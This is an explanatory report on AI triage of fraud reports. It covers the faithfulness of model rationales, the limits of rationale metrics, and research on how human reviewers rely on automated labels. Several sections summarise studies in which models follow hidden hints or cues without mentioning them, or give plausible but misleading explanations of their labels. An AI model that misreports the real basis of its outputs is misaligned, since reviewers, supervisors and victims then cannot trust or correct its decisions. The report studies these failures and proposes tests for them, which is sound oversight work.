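Error rates describe thousands of labels together, but a reviewer has to judge one label on one report, often with the model's rationale to help. The reviewer needs to know whether the rationale is *plausible* (it reads as a good reason for the label), *supported* (the narrative contains what it mentions) and *faithful* (it describes what actually led the model to the label).

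A rationale can be plausible and supported without being faithful. Suppose a model labels the bookkeeper's report "victim at risk" and gives the reason "The victim says she no longer sees much point in anything." That is a good reason, and she did write it. The centre then makes altered copies of her report and runs the model 30 times on each, with these invented results:

| Version of the report | Times labelled "victim at risk" |
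|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 30 |
| Sentence about seeing no point removed | 28 of 30 |
| Payment day changed from Friday to Thursday | 29 of 30 |
| Age changed from 71 to 41 | 2 of 30 |

The model was responding to her age. This doesn't harm the bookkeeper, who gets her phone call either way. But the model would miss a 41-year-old who wrote the same sentence, and reviewers who had read hundreds of these rationales would believe that it recognised despair.

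### What ROUGE and BERTScore measure

Developers often score rationales by comparing them with reasons that people wrote for the same labels. ROUGE measures how many words the two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L counts the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual formula is

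score = 2 × shared items / (items in the rationale + items in the human reason)

Suppose a person writes "The victim sent savings to a fake trading site" and the model writes "The victim sent savings to a genuine trading site". Each sentence has nine words and they share eight, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 8/9, or 0.89. They share six of their eight adjacent word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The scores are high even though the one different word reverses the meaning.

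BERTScore also gives credit for different words with similar meanings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The method then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. Scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale because most words in one English sentence have a fairly close match in another.

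Neither measure can detect unfaithfulness, because both compare two texts and neither uses any information about how the model chose its label. The scores would stay the same if the labels came from a coin toss and the rationales didn't change. In the bookkeeper's case, the unfaithful rationale would score very well against a human reason that cited the same sentence, while the faithful one, "The victim is 71", would score badly on ROUGE.

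### BEACON's rationale scores

*BEACON* reports these scores for its rationales and for those of the original Mistral model:

| Measure | Mistral, all labels | BEACON, all labels | Mistral, Escalation | BEACON, Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

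The developers scored a rationale only if both the model and the annotators applied the label. Counts consistent with the published results give about 290 scored rationales for BEACON and 255 for Mistral, and the two sets do not all concern the same labels and narratives. The developers did not score the rationales for BEACON's 21 false alarms or Mistral's 116. A police force most needs to examine those, since a convincing reason for a wrong label could stop a reviewer from correcting it.

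Scoring explanations only when the label was correct also helps explain why Mistral reached a BERTScore of 0.90 before any fine-tuning, even though its labels were less accurate than always giving the more common answer. When a label is correct, the narrative usually contains an obvious reason for it, which most fluent models will describe in similar terms. The rise to 0.93 is therefore little evidence of how either model chose its labels.

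Escalation has one of the largest gains in ROUGE-L, from 0.20 to 0.64, but BEACON's score comes from a single rationale because the model found only one of the nine real cases. The three ROUGE scores could come from, for example, a rationale and a human reason that total 22 words and share seven words and five word pairs. The developers present the gain as a substantial improvement in explaining how a fraud intensifies.

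The overall rise in ROUGE probably reflects more useful reasons. The developers found that Mistral wrote generic reasons such as "the attacker hides their identity", while BEACON mentioned details such as VPN use or cryptocurrency payments. Some of the gain may only reflect style, because BEACON was trained on thousands of short reasons in a set format and Mistral was not.

The developers also say that the scores "quantify the faithfulness of the model's reasoning to human-provided rationales". Faithfulness in this sense means agreement with what people wrote, which is closer to plausibility. They conclude that BEACON gives "substantially more faithful and interpretable explanations", but they never altered a narrative to see whether the label changed as the rationale implied. They acknowledge that rationales for complicated cases sometimes leave out important steps.

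BEACON's output format raises further doubt. The model writes each "Yes" or "No" before the reason for it, so the reason cannot have influenced that label, though it could influence later ones because earlier output becomes part of the model's input. A reason written afterwards may still be accurate, but this has to be tested.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a known influence in the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

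In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

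Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it in only 35.5%. Fraud reports contain similar cues, such as the category a victim picked from a menu, a call handler's remark that the case "looks civil", or a label from an earlier assessment. If a model follows the call handler but cites only the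 narrative in its rationale, a reviewer will mistake its answer for a second, independent opinion.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted any matching keyword as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. The results show that omissions are common, but a police force could not apply these rates to its own model.

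A reviewer may also see less than the researchers did. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter visible answer, and many systems display only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and visible answer | 32.4% |
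| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint never appeared in the visible answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but it appeared in 93% of the model's working texts. The keyword search behind these figures is crude, and in some cases the model might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. Even so, the gap is large enough that a centre using a reasoning model should keep the working text as well as the short rationale.

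Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model. They replaced reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful with three dots. This changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered even though it did not mention the hint. When they sampled 16 responses to each question with a professor's hint, one small model acknowledged the hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Sampling more responses barely helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

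Omitting a hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. But a reviewer who reads one rationale gets no benefit from the 15 others the model might have written. If a call handler's remark decided the label, leaving it out of that rationale is a serious fault, whether researchers call it incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

### Edits that should change the label

A faithful rationale should also help someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of short descriptions that differed in one or two details. The models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, which is closer to labelling reports than the multiple-choice tests are.

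Five other models acted as predictors. Each saw a description, the tested model's answer and the altered description, and predicted the tested model's new answer, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, they gain 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 27% of the possible improvement. Measured this way, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including stronger ones. This is the best evidence that written reasons contain information about how a model decides.

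However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new answer wrong. For the leading commercial models, the share was mostly between 6% and 9%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Such failures were not mainly about sex, race or age. In the income-prediction task, changes in education and occupation were more likely to expose a misleading explanation.

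The descriptions were tidy lists of facts, so misleading explanations could be more or less common with victims' narratives. If the rate were 7%, a centre reading 670 flagged reports a month would see about 47 explanations that seriously misrepresented how the model behaves, and it could not identify them from their wording.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the real causes of a model's responses. Their system finds an unexpected response, proposes explanations and tests them by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated which numbers a short piece of code could return. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

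The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict which edits would change the response, though such tools had worked on models with implanted behaviours. A police force therefore can't yet rely on such a tool to find the real reason for a label. Editing the text and running the model again is still more reliable.

### What joint training does and does not secure

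BEACON's developers trained labels and rationales together, which might seem to tie each reason to its label. The training formula shows why it need not. For one label and its reason, the probability that training tries to raise splits into two parts:

log p(label, reason | narrative) = log p(label | narrative) + log p(reason | narrative, label)

The model can improve the first part of the formula by using any feature that predicts the label, including the victim's age. It can improve the second by learning what people or other models usually write to justify that label. Training on both parts adjusts the same weights, so the label and the written reasons may come to depend on some of the same features, but the formula has no penalty if they don't.

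Joint training teaches BEACON to give a reason for every positive label, in a consistent format and with the right vocabulary and details from the narrative. This makes its rationales more plausible and probably better supported. But the reasons it learned from were written by other models, so they could not describe how BEACON would later decide.

A system for sorting computer security alerts shows how training can select for reasoning that sounds plausible. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a model to reason before calling an alert malicious or benign. When it got a training example wrong, they gave a model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Some of the results mentioned that the answer had been provided, so the researchers kept only those that "read as genuine independent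 analysis", even though the model had been given the answer in those cases too.

Training can reward faithfulness more directly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. After this training, the second model was about 35 percentage points better at detecting whether a planted cue had influenced an answer. With more general changes to the question, the improvement was only two points. The method also did not generalize to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it.

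Karvonen and colleagues trained models on written explanations of the models' own behaviour, with mixed results. After training, a model's explanations helped weaker models predict what it would do, but misled stronger models with specific claims that were often wrong. A centre should therefore test whether a trained model's explanations are faithful, even if it was trained to make them so.

### Checking quotations and codebook clauses

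The easiest safeguard is to require the model to support every positive label with an exact quotation from the narrative. Software can then search the narrative for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, and send the report to a person if the words are missing. The search takes a fraction of a second, so a centre can check every report, and it catches every invented quotation.

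A quotation can pass the check and still be misleading. If the bookkeeper wrote "I never gave him my password", the words "gave him my password" would pass. Victims also paste in messages from offenders, so a threat of self-harm might be an offender's attempt at blackmail rather than a sign of the victim's state of mind. Showing the whole passage and its author makes these errors easier to spot. The check also does not test faithfulness. The sentence about seeing no point in anything would pass, although it had almost no effect on the label in the invented example.

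A reason is easier to dispute if it cites a codebook clause. If a model cites "Clause 3: a further payment is due within seven days" and then quotes the report, a reviewer can check whether the quotation meets the clause. But a model can still choose the label first and then pick a clause and quotation to fit it.

In a stricter design, the model answers each clause separately and ordinary software combines the answers. For "victim at risk", the rule might flag any report that expresses hopelessness or mentions a payment due within seven days. The bookkeeper's report meets both conditions, and the record shows exactly how they produced the label. Young describes an earlier method with the same advantage, in which a model translates a question into code and the code produces the answer. The Dutch police also use explicit rules in a system for assessing fraud reports.

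This makes the step from clauses to label faithful by design, but the model's answers to the clauses may not be faithful. Her age could still affect whether the model marks her words as expressing hopelessness. The rule will also miss any danger that its writers did not think of. For labels with clear definitions, these drawbacks are probably acceptable, because anyone can inspect the rule and correct it.

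### Writing the reason before the label

If the model writes its reasoning before the label, the reasoning can influence the label, but whether it does depends on the case. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off models' solutions to mathematics problems after each step and had the model finish from there 50 times. They counted a step as important if adding it clearly changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, a sentence about a possible error in the position of a point raised that share from about 52% to 94%. An earlier sentence that also raised the possibility of an error had no effect.

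Other language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying which steps mattered. On easier problems, more solutions contained no step that mattered, because the model was already likely to reach its answer before it wrote anything. The tests used small models and mathematics problems, but a plain fraud report may well be similarly easy. The model could settle on "investment fraud" as soon as it has read the narrative, in which case the reasoning it writes afterwards would not have determined the category.

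Khanna and colleagues' work on security alerts shows two drawbacks of prioritizing the model's reasoning. An automatic search for the best prompt reached 87.5% accuracy, but it produced rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign if a number passed 70. When the researchers also required broader reasoning that was more useful to analysts, the best prompt reached only 72.0%. Further training raised accuracy to 87.7% on the same validation data. The rejected rules may have been brittle, as the researchers argue, but an auditor could have checked them more easily than a paragraph of reasoning.

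The other drawback is that the label's probability stops being useful as a confidence score. Once the model has written "this is malicious" in its reasons, it is almost certain to give the same label, whether or not it is right. The researchers had to train a second model to estimate whether each label was correct. A centre that uses the label's probability to set thresholds or defer uncertain reports would have the same problem.

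### Altering the report and running it again

Of these remedies, only testing altered copies directly checks whether a rationale is faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three versions of this test. The researcher can remove the words the model called important, ask the model to redact the text itself, or ask it to edit the text so that the label changes. In each case, the researcher then runs the model on the altered text to see whether its prediction changes as expected.

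The new run has to start in a fresh session because, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) warns, the model's original answer can bias the second one if it is still in the context. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also checks whether the edited words are ones that people had marked as evidence. A model might change its label by altering an irrelevant word. That edit would accurately show something the label depends on, but the dependence would be a fault in the model.

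A rationale can still be true if the label stays the same after a detail it cites is removed. The bookkeeper's report contains two signs of urgency, the release fee and the Friday deadline. If either is enough for the label, removing one would not change it, even if the model had used both. A tester should therefore also remove both together, and try a copy that keeps them but leaves out other details.

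Labels can also change after edits that should not matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the explanations models write about themselves, and points out that deleting a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output. This sensitivity is a good reason to include harmless edits for comparison, like the changed payment day in the example, and to run each version many times. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less.

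They estimate that a full investigation takes five to 15 edits and costs about $1 to $2. A centre could therefore investigate 100 reports a month for $100 to $200, plus staff time. It might also need to run everything on its own computers to protect victims' data. Investigating every report would not be sensible, but a random sample would show how often rationales fail for each label, and staff could add any report where a victim or reviewer disputes the rationale.

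### When a reason only needs to point to the passage

A practical reply is that a rationale can be useful without describing how the model works. In a three-page narrative, it can direct a reviewer straight to the sentence about a payment on Friday, and the reviewer can then decide whether the victim needs a call. Search engines are useful in the same way, although few users know why one page ranks above another.

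When a reviewer decides from the narrative itself and uses the model's rationale only to find relevant passages, a quotation checked against the narrative matters more than whether the rationale is faithful to how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful rationale that points to a real sign of danger still helps the victim, and the reviewer can reject a poor one after reading the passage. This depends on reviewers actually reading the passage, and a fluent rationale may make them less inclined to.

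Anyone who uses the rationale to judge the model needs more than a pointer. A supervisor needs to know what drives the model's labels to tell whether it treats older and younger victims differently, or whether it will cope with a new kind of scam. A victim who asks why the centre closed her report needs to know this too. If the answer cites a missing account number when the real cause was a call handler's remark, she may spend weeks finding the number and get the same result.

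Pointers also don't help with reports that the model leaves unflagged. BEACON gives reasons only for the labels it assigns, so if it misses a victim's report, there is no rationale to check. Asking for a reason for every "no" would produce more text, but those reasons could not quote a sentence that the model had overlooked.

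## Experiments on people who review automated labels

Human review protects a victim from a wrong label only if the reviewer notices and changes it. In November 2025, researchers, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop on testing language models for UK policing. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the workshop's findings in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*. They call human oversight "a fragile safeguard" and want evaluators to check whether officers really exercise the "final say".

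Experiments give a rough idea of what such a check might find. Reviewers corrected some wrong labels but missed many errors that depended on a codebook rule, and seeing a suggested label changed what they chose. Only a few of these experiments involved police, and none had fraud investigators review a language model's labels.

### Dutch officers and advice that matched their judgement

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to advice from a mock AI system. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose which of two locations to cover to cut off the fleeing suspects. The system recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand about which location they would normally pick. For the robbery, they would pick the location near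 the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

The advice either matched this usual choice or contradicted it, and it came with or without a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings over 294 completed scenarios.

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
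|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched their own view, while explanations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias (the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing view) than to automation bias.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Officers' trust in advice that went against their judgement was still well above the midpoint of 4, and advice that matched their judgement scored only about 0.4 of a point higher. The link between trust and action was also modest, with each extra point of trust associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. The researchers did not treat either location as correct, so the results can't show whether officers caught mistakes.

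If reviewers at a reporting centre behave this way, they will tend to correct the errors they would not have made and leave the ones they share with the model. A reviewer who thinks that investigating dating frauds never produces results would accept a low rank for the bookkeeper's report and question a high one. A model trained on past referrals learns from the decisions of such reviewers, so human review is least likely to catch the errors the model learned from them.

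In another police experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system. The combined explanations made retired officers trust the system more, but their decisions did not improve.

### Citizens who receive a recommendation

The Dutch police also use software to assess reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* describes research on whether explaining the software's decisions affects citizens' trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 people. Explanations of any kind increased trust and trust-related behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to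 the effort of explaining, regardless of the explanation's content.

Explanations raised citizens' trust but had no significant effect on the trust of the officers in Selten's experiment, perhaps because the officers could compare the advice with their own experience, which most citizens lack. Greater trust is welcome when the recommendation is right, but if the software wrongly advises a victim not to file a report, an explanation may make the victim more likely to give up. A police force therefore can't use citizens' trust as evidence that its recommendations are sound.

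### How suggestions change the labels people choose

Labelling text resembles sorting fraud reports more than choosing where to intercept a suspect does. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. The table shows the results for 200 New York excerpts about health and vaccination.

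| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its F1 rose by 0.32 only because the workers whose labels it was scored against had seen its answers.

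Some of the changes may have been improvements, since the codebook was difficult and unaided workers often disagreed. But the assisted labels can't show how accurate the model is, and they distort counts. One label marked people who based their vaccination decisions on data. Unaided workers gave it to four excerpts, and workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions gave it to 19.

If a fraud centre builds a test set by having staff correct the model's labels, it may overstate the model's accuracy in the same way. The same concern applies to Relins and Birks's study of UK incident logs, because the reviewer saw the model's label before judging it. Staff should label test reports without seeing the model's answers.

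The suggestions did not save time either, although workers who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain some of the delay. *AnnoABSA* (2026), a test of software for labelling opinions in text, however, found that suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. That result comes from only eight pairs of measurements, but the paper also cites savings of 36% for labelling X-ray images and 73% for finding propaganda in tweets. Time savings therefore seem to depend on the task, and a centre would have to measure its own.

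People usually like having a model's help. Annotators in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) called the model's labels and explanations extremely helpful and said they made a hard task easy. Schroeder's workers also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding. Staff satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a review process works.

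### Which errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the task's definitions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

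In fraud reports, a wrong digit in an account number is the first kind of error, and a mistaken "identity theft" label is more like the last. In the earlier example, 490 of a centre's 670 flagged reports were false alarms. If staff caught only 31% of the false alarms and confirmed every urgent report, they would wrongly confirm 338 reports, and the centre would record a precision of 77% when the true figure was 27%. Trained staff may well do better on a label they use every day, but the centre would need to measure how much better before using their decisions to judge the model.

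Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures by mistake. Their overall accuracy was 68%, about the same as the other group's 66%. A triage screen that asks staff for a written justification only when they overrule the model may similarly discourage them from overruling it.

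People with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, nor did whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. The workshop's participants expected experienced officers to be the best judges of a model's output, and Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving such officers priority access. Experience plausibly helps officers judge codebook errors, but it could also strengthen the selective trust that Selten and colleagues found.

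### Written explanations when the model is wrong

*Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 paper on whether a model's reasons help people spot its errors, cites several studies from 2021 to 2025 in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Newer experiments mostly show the same effect, though results are mixed.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online workers to classify news excerpts as left, centre or right. The workers then saw a GPT model's label and reasons, and answered again. The model's label matched the publisher's usual political rating only about half the time, but workers became more confident whether it matched or not. Agreement with the model rose from 63% to 68% when it gave a one-sentence reason, and from 59% to 75% when it gave three points. The model sometimes gave the same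 article different labels in the two versions, so the length of the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used exam problems with definite answers, whereas the news labels were a matter of interpretation. The researchers chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most participants could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned a small payment for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

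| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations and full reasoning persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, so people's judgements became slightly more accurate overall. The full reasoning did not raise acceptance of wrong answers.

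Participants who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they still accepted nearly half of them. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. Participants preferred the one-sided explanation, which led them to accept the most wrong answers. They rated it helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the version with both sides.

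### When explanations help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's written explanations clearly helped people answer verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The model, ChatGPT-5, was wrong on four of the ten questions that the researchers selected. When it was wrong, people who saw only its answer gave the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its explanation. When it was right, 62.5% of responses agreed with it without the explanation and 89% with it. Overall accuracy was 48.5% for people who saw only the answer, 72.5% for people who also saw the explanation, and 60% for the model on its own.

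The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, where people who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16% of wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate (49%).

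The experiments were small, with 20 people in each group for the main comparisons. In the LSAT experiment, the researchers report the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one may be a copying mistake.

The difference is most likely due to how easily readers can check the explanations. They can compare an explanation of a verbal question with the paragraph it refers to, but they have to match an explanation of a visual puzzle to shapes. In Palod's study, participants could read the explanations but mostly lacked the knowledge to test them. Fraud narratives are closer to the verbal questions, at least when the label depends on something the victim wrote. A ranking that depends on other reports in the database is much harder to check from the narrative.

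Expertise seems to matter too. Among Palod's participants who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. Time pressure may make reviewers' judgments worse, since Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. None of these participants faced consequences as serious as missing a victim in danger, so the experiments can't show whether higher stakes would make reviewers more careful.

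### Designs for review

The two police experiments tested explanations but did not compare ways of organising the review. The evidence for the review designs below comes mainly from online workers and other members of the public. None of the experiments described here tested these designs with investigators.

Reviewers can read a report and record their own label before seeing the model's. Wang's participants worked this way, as did the 27 people in Cohen's puzzle test, but neither study compared this with showing the model's answer from the start. In the puzzle test, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the model.

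That resistance helps only if the first answer was right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting people to think harder reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes appropriate reliance as neither stubbornly rejecting AI advice nor complacently accepting it.

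Having reviewers judge each report before they see the suggested label also loses much of the time that the label might save. A centre could do this only for a random sample of reports, which would also give it test labels that the model had not influenced.

**Showing evidence without a verdict.** The screen shows the relevant passages and extracted facts, and the reviewer chooses the label. Earlier experiments cited in *PaperTrail* (2026) found that withholding the model's direct answer reduces over-reliance, but often takes more time and does not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Links to sources help people reject wrong answers, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind them. A triage screen should therefore show the victim's words directly rather than behind a link.

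When participants in the UK workshop tested software that summarised police video, they similarly wanted time-stamped bullet points, because a polished narrative might lead officers to infer things that the recording did not show. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend building such "deliberate frictions" into police software, but this recommendation comes from a workshop, not an experiment.

*Taking down malicious webshops*, a Dutch master's thesis, describes a tool designed for analysts at the national reporting centre for internet fraud. The tool lists signs that a web shop is genuine alongside signs that it is fraudulent, much like the arguments for and against in Palod's experiment. It is meant to save time by replacing manual searches, but analysts could decide faster without catching more errors.

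Similar past cases are another kind of evidence. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which similar examples were the only type of explanation that improved people's performance, both on data tables and on text. A fraud centre could show the two past reports most like the new one, with the labels staff finally agreed on.

If one reader misses 69% of codebook errors, as in Beck's experiment, two readers who err independently would both miss about 48%. But both may find the same reports difficult, and seeing the same suggested label makes their mistakes more alike. In Schroeder's experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38% once they saw the suggestions. Two reviewers who have both seen the model's label therefore provide much less than two independent checks. Because a second reader is expensive, it makes most sense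 to use one for reports that the centre is about to close.

A supervisor can test reviewers by adding reports with known answers to the queue, deliberately mislabelling some, and counting how many of the wrong labels reviewers correct. Beck and colleagues did essentially this with emissions figures. If reviewers corrected half of 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so a small centre would need to combine several months of results. The planted reports should be invented or come from finished cases, so that no victim's open case is deliberately mislabelled.

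**Counting how often reviewers overrule the model** is easy because the software can record every change, but the rate alone doesn't show whether they are catching its errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 reports. One reviewer overrules exactly those 20, while another overrules 20 at random and probably corrects only about four of the errors. Both have an overrule rate of 20%. Planted cases would show the difference between them, because the centre can calculate how often each reviewer rejects wrong labels and how often each rejects right ones.

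Review time alone is also a poor measure. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that officers who work faster may be accepting output uncritically, and suggest that those who save no time may be thinking about it. But slow reviewers may also be struggling with the software, so a centre would still need to check how many errors reviewers catch.

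## Systems in use and false reports

It is hard to tell from public documents which police bodies use a language model to sort fraud reports. Operators write about "analytics", "intelligence" and "AI", and any of these can mean a keyword search, a database that matches account numbers or a model that reads whole narratives. Some projects in the news are still prototypes or plans.

### Report Fraud and other British systems

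Report Fraud starts sorting reports before anyone reads the victim's narrative. Its website asks victims a structured set of questions to identify the type of fraud, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and directs them elsewhere if the matter belongs with the tax authority or a local police force. The report then goes to a new analysis system called the National Crime Analysis Service and to a unit that the City of London Police oversees. Hogan Lovells found the official description of what happens to a report almost identical to Action Fraud's.

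The Record's *As fraud surges, UK prepares to replace its broken reporting service* reported that the crime and intelligence system behind Report Fraud runs on Foundry, a data platform from the US company Palantir. The system had been operating since November 2024, about a year before victims could use the new website. Foundry automatically compares the evidence in different reports so that analysts can spot patterns and send packages of intelligence for investigation. A later article, The Record's *UK launches landmark 'Report Fraud' service to tackle cybercrime and fraud*, says that the service also uses Microsoft products and works in real time, whereas the old system exchanged data in batches.

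None of this requires a language model, since ordinary database software can match two reports that share an account number. In its launch statement, the City of London Police called Report Fraud a "reporting, triage and intelligence platform" and did not mention AI. Report Fraud's *Privacy information* lists assessing reports and analysing intelligence among the uses of victims' data, which could mean work done by people or by a model. The service may already use a language model, but these documents do not establish that it does. The launch statement also gives no error rates. The force reported faster reviews for the first half of 2026, which could be due to the structured questions, real-time processing or staffing changes.

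The company responsible for the reporting form has also changed. City of London Police's *New suppliers appointed for Action Fraud service replacement* (2023) named Capita as the supplier of the contact centre, website and reporting tool, and PwC as the supplier of the crime and intelligence technology. Capita left in May 2025, by mutual agreement, according to the force. Finding out why the form's questions steer victims towards one fraud type rather than another may therefore require asking more than one company.

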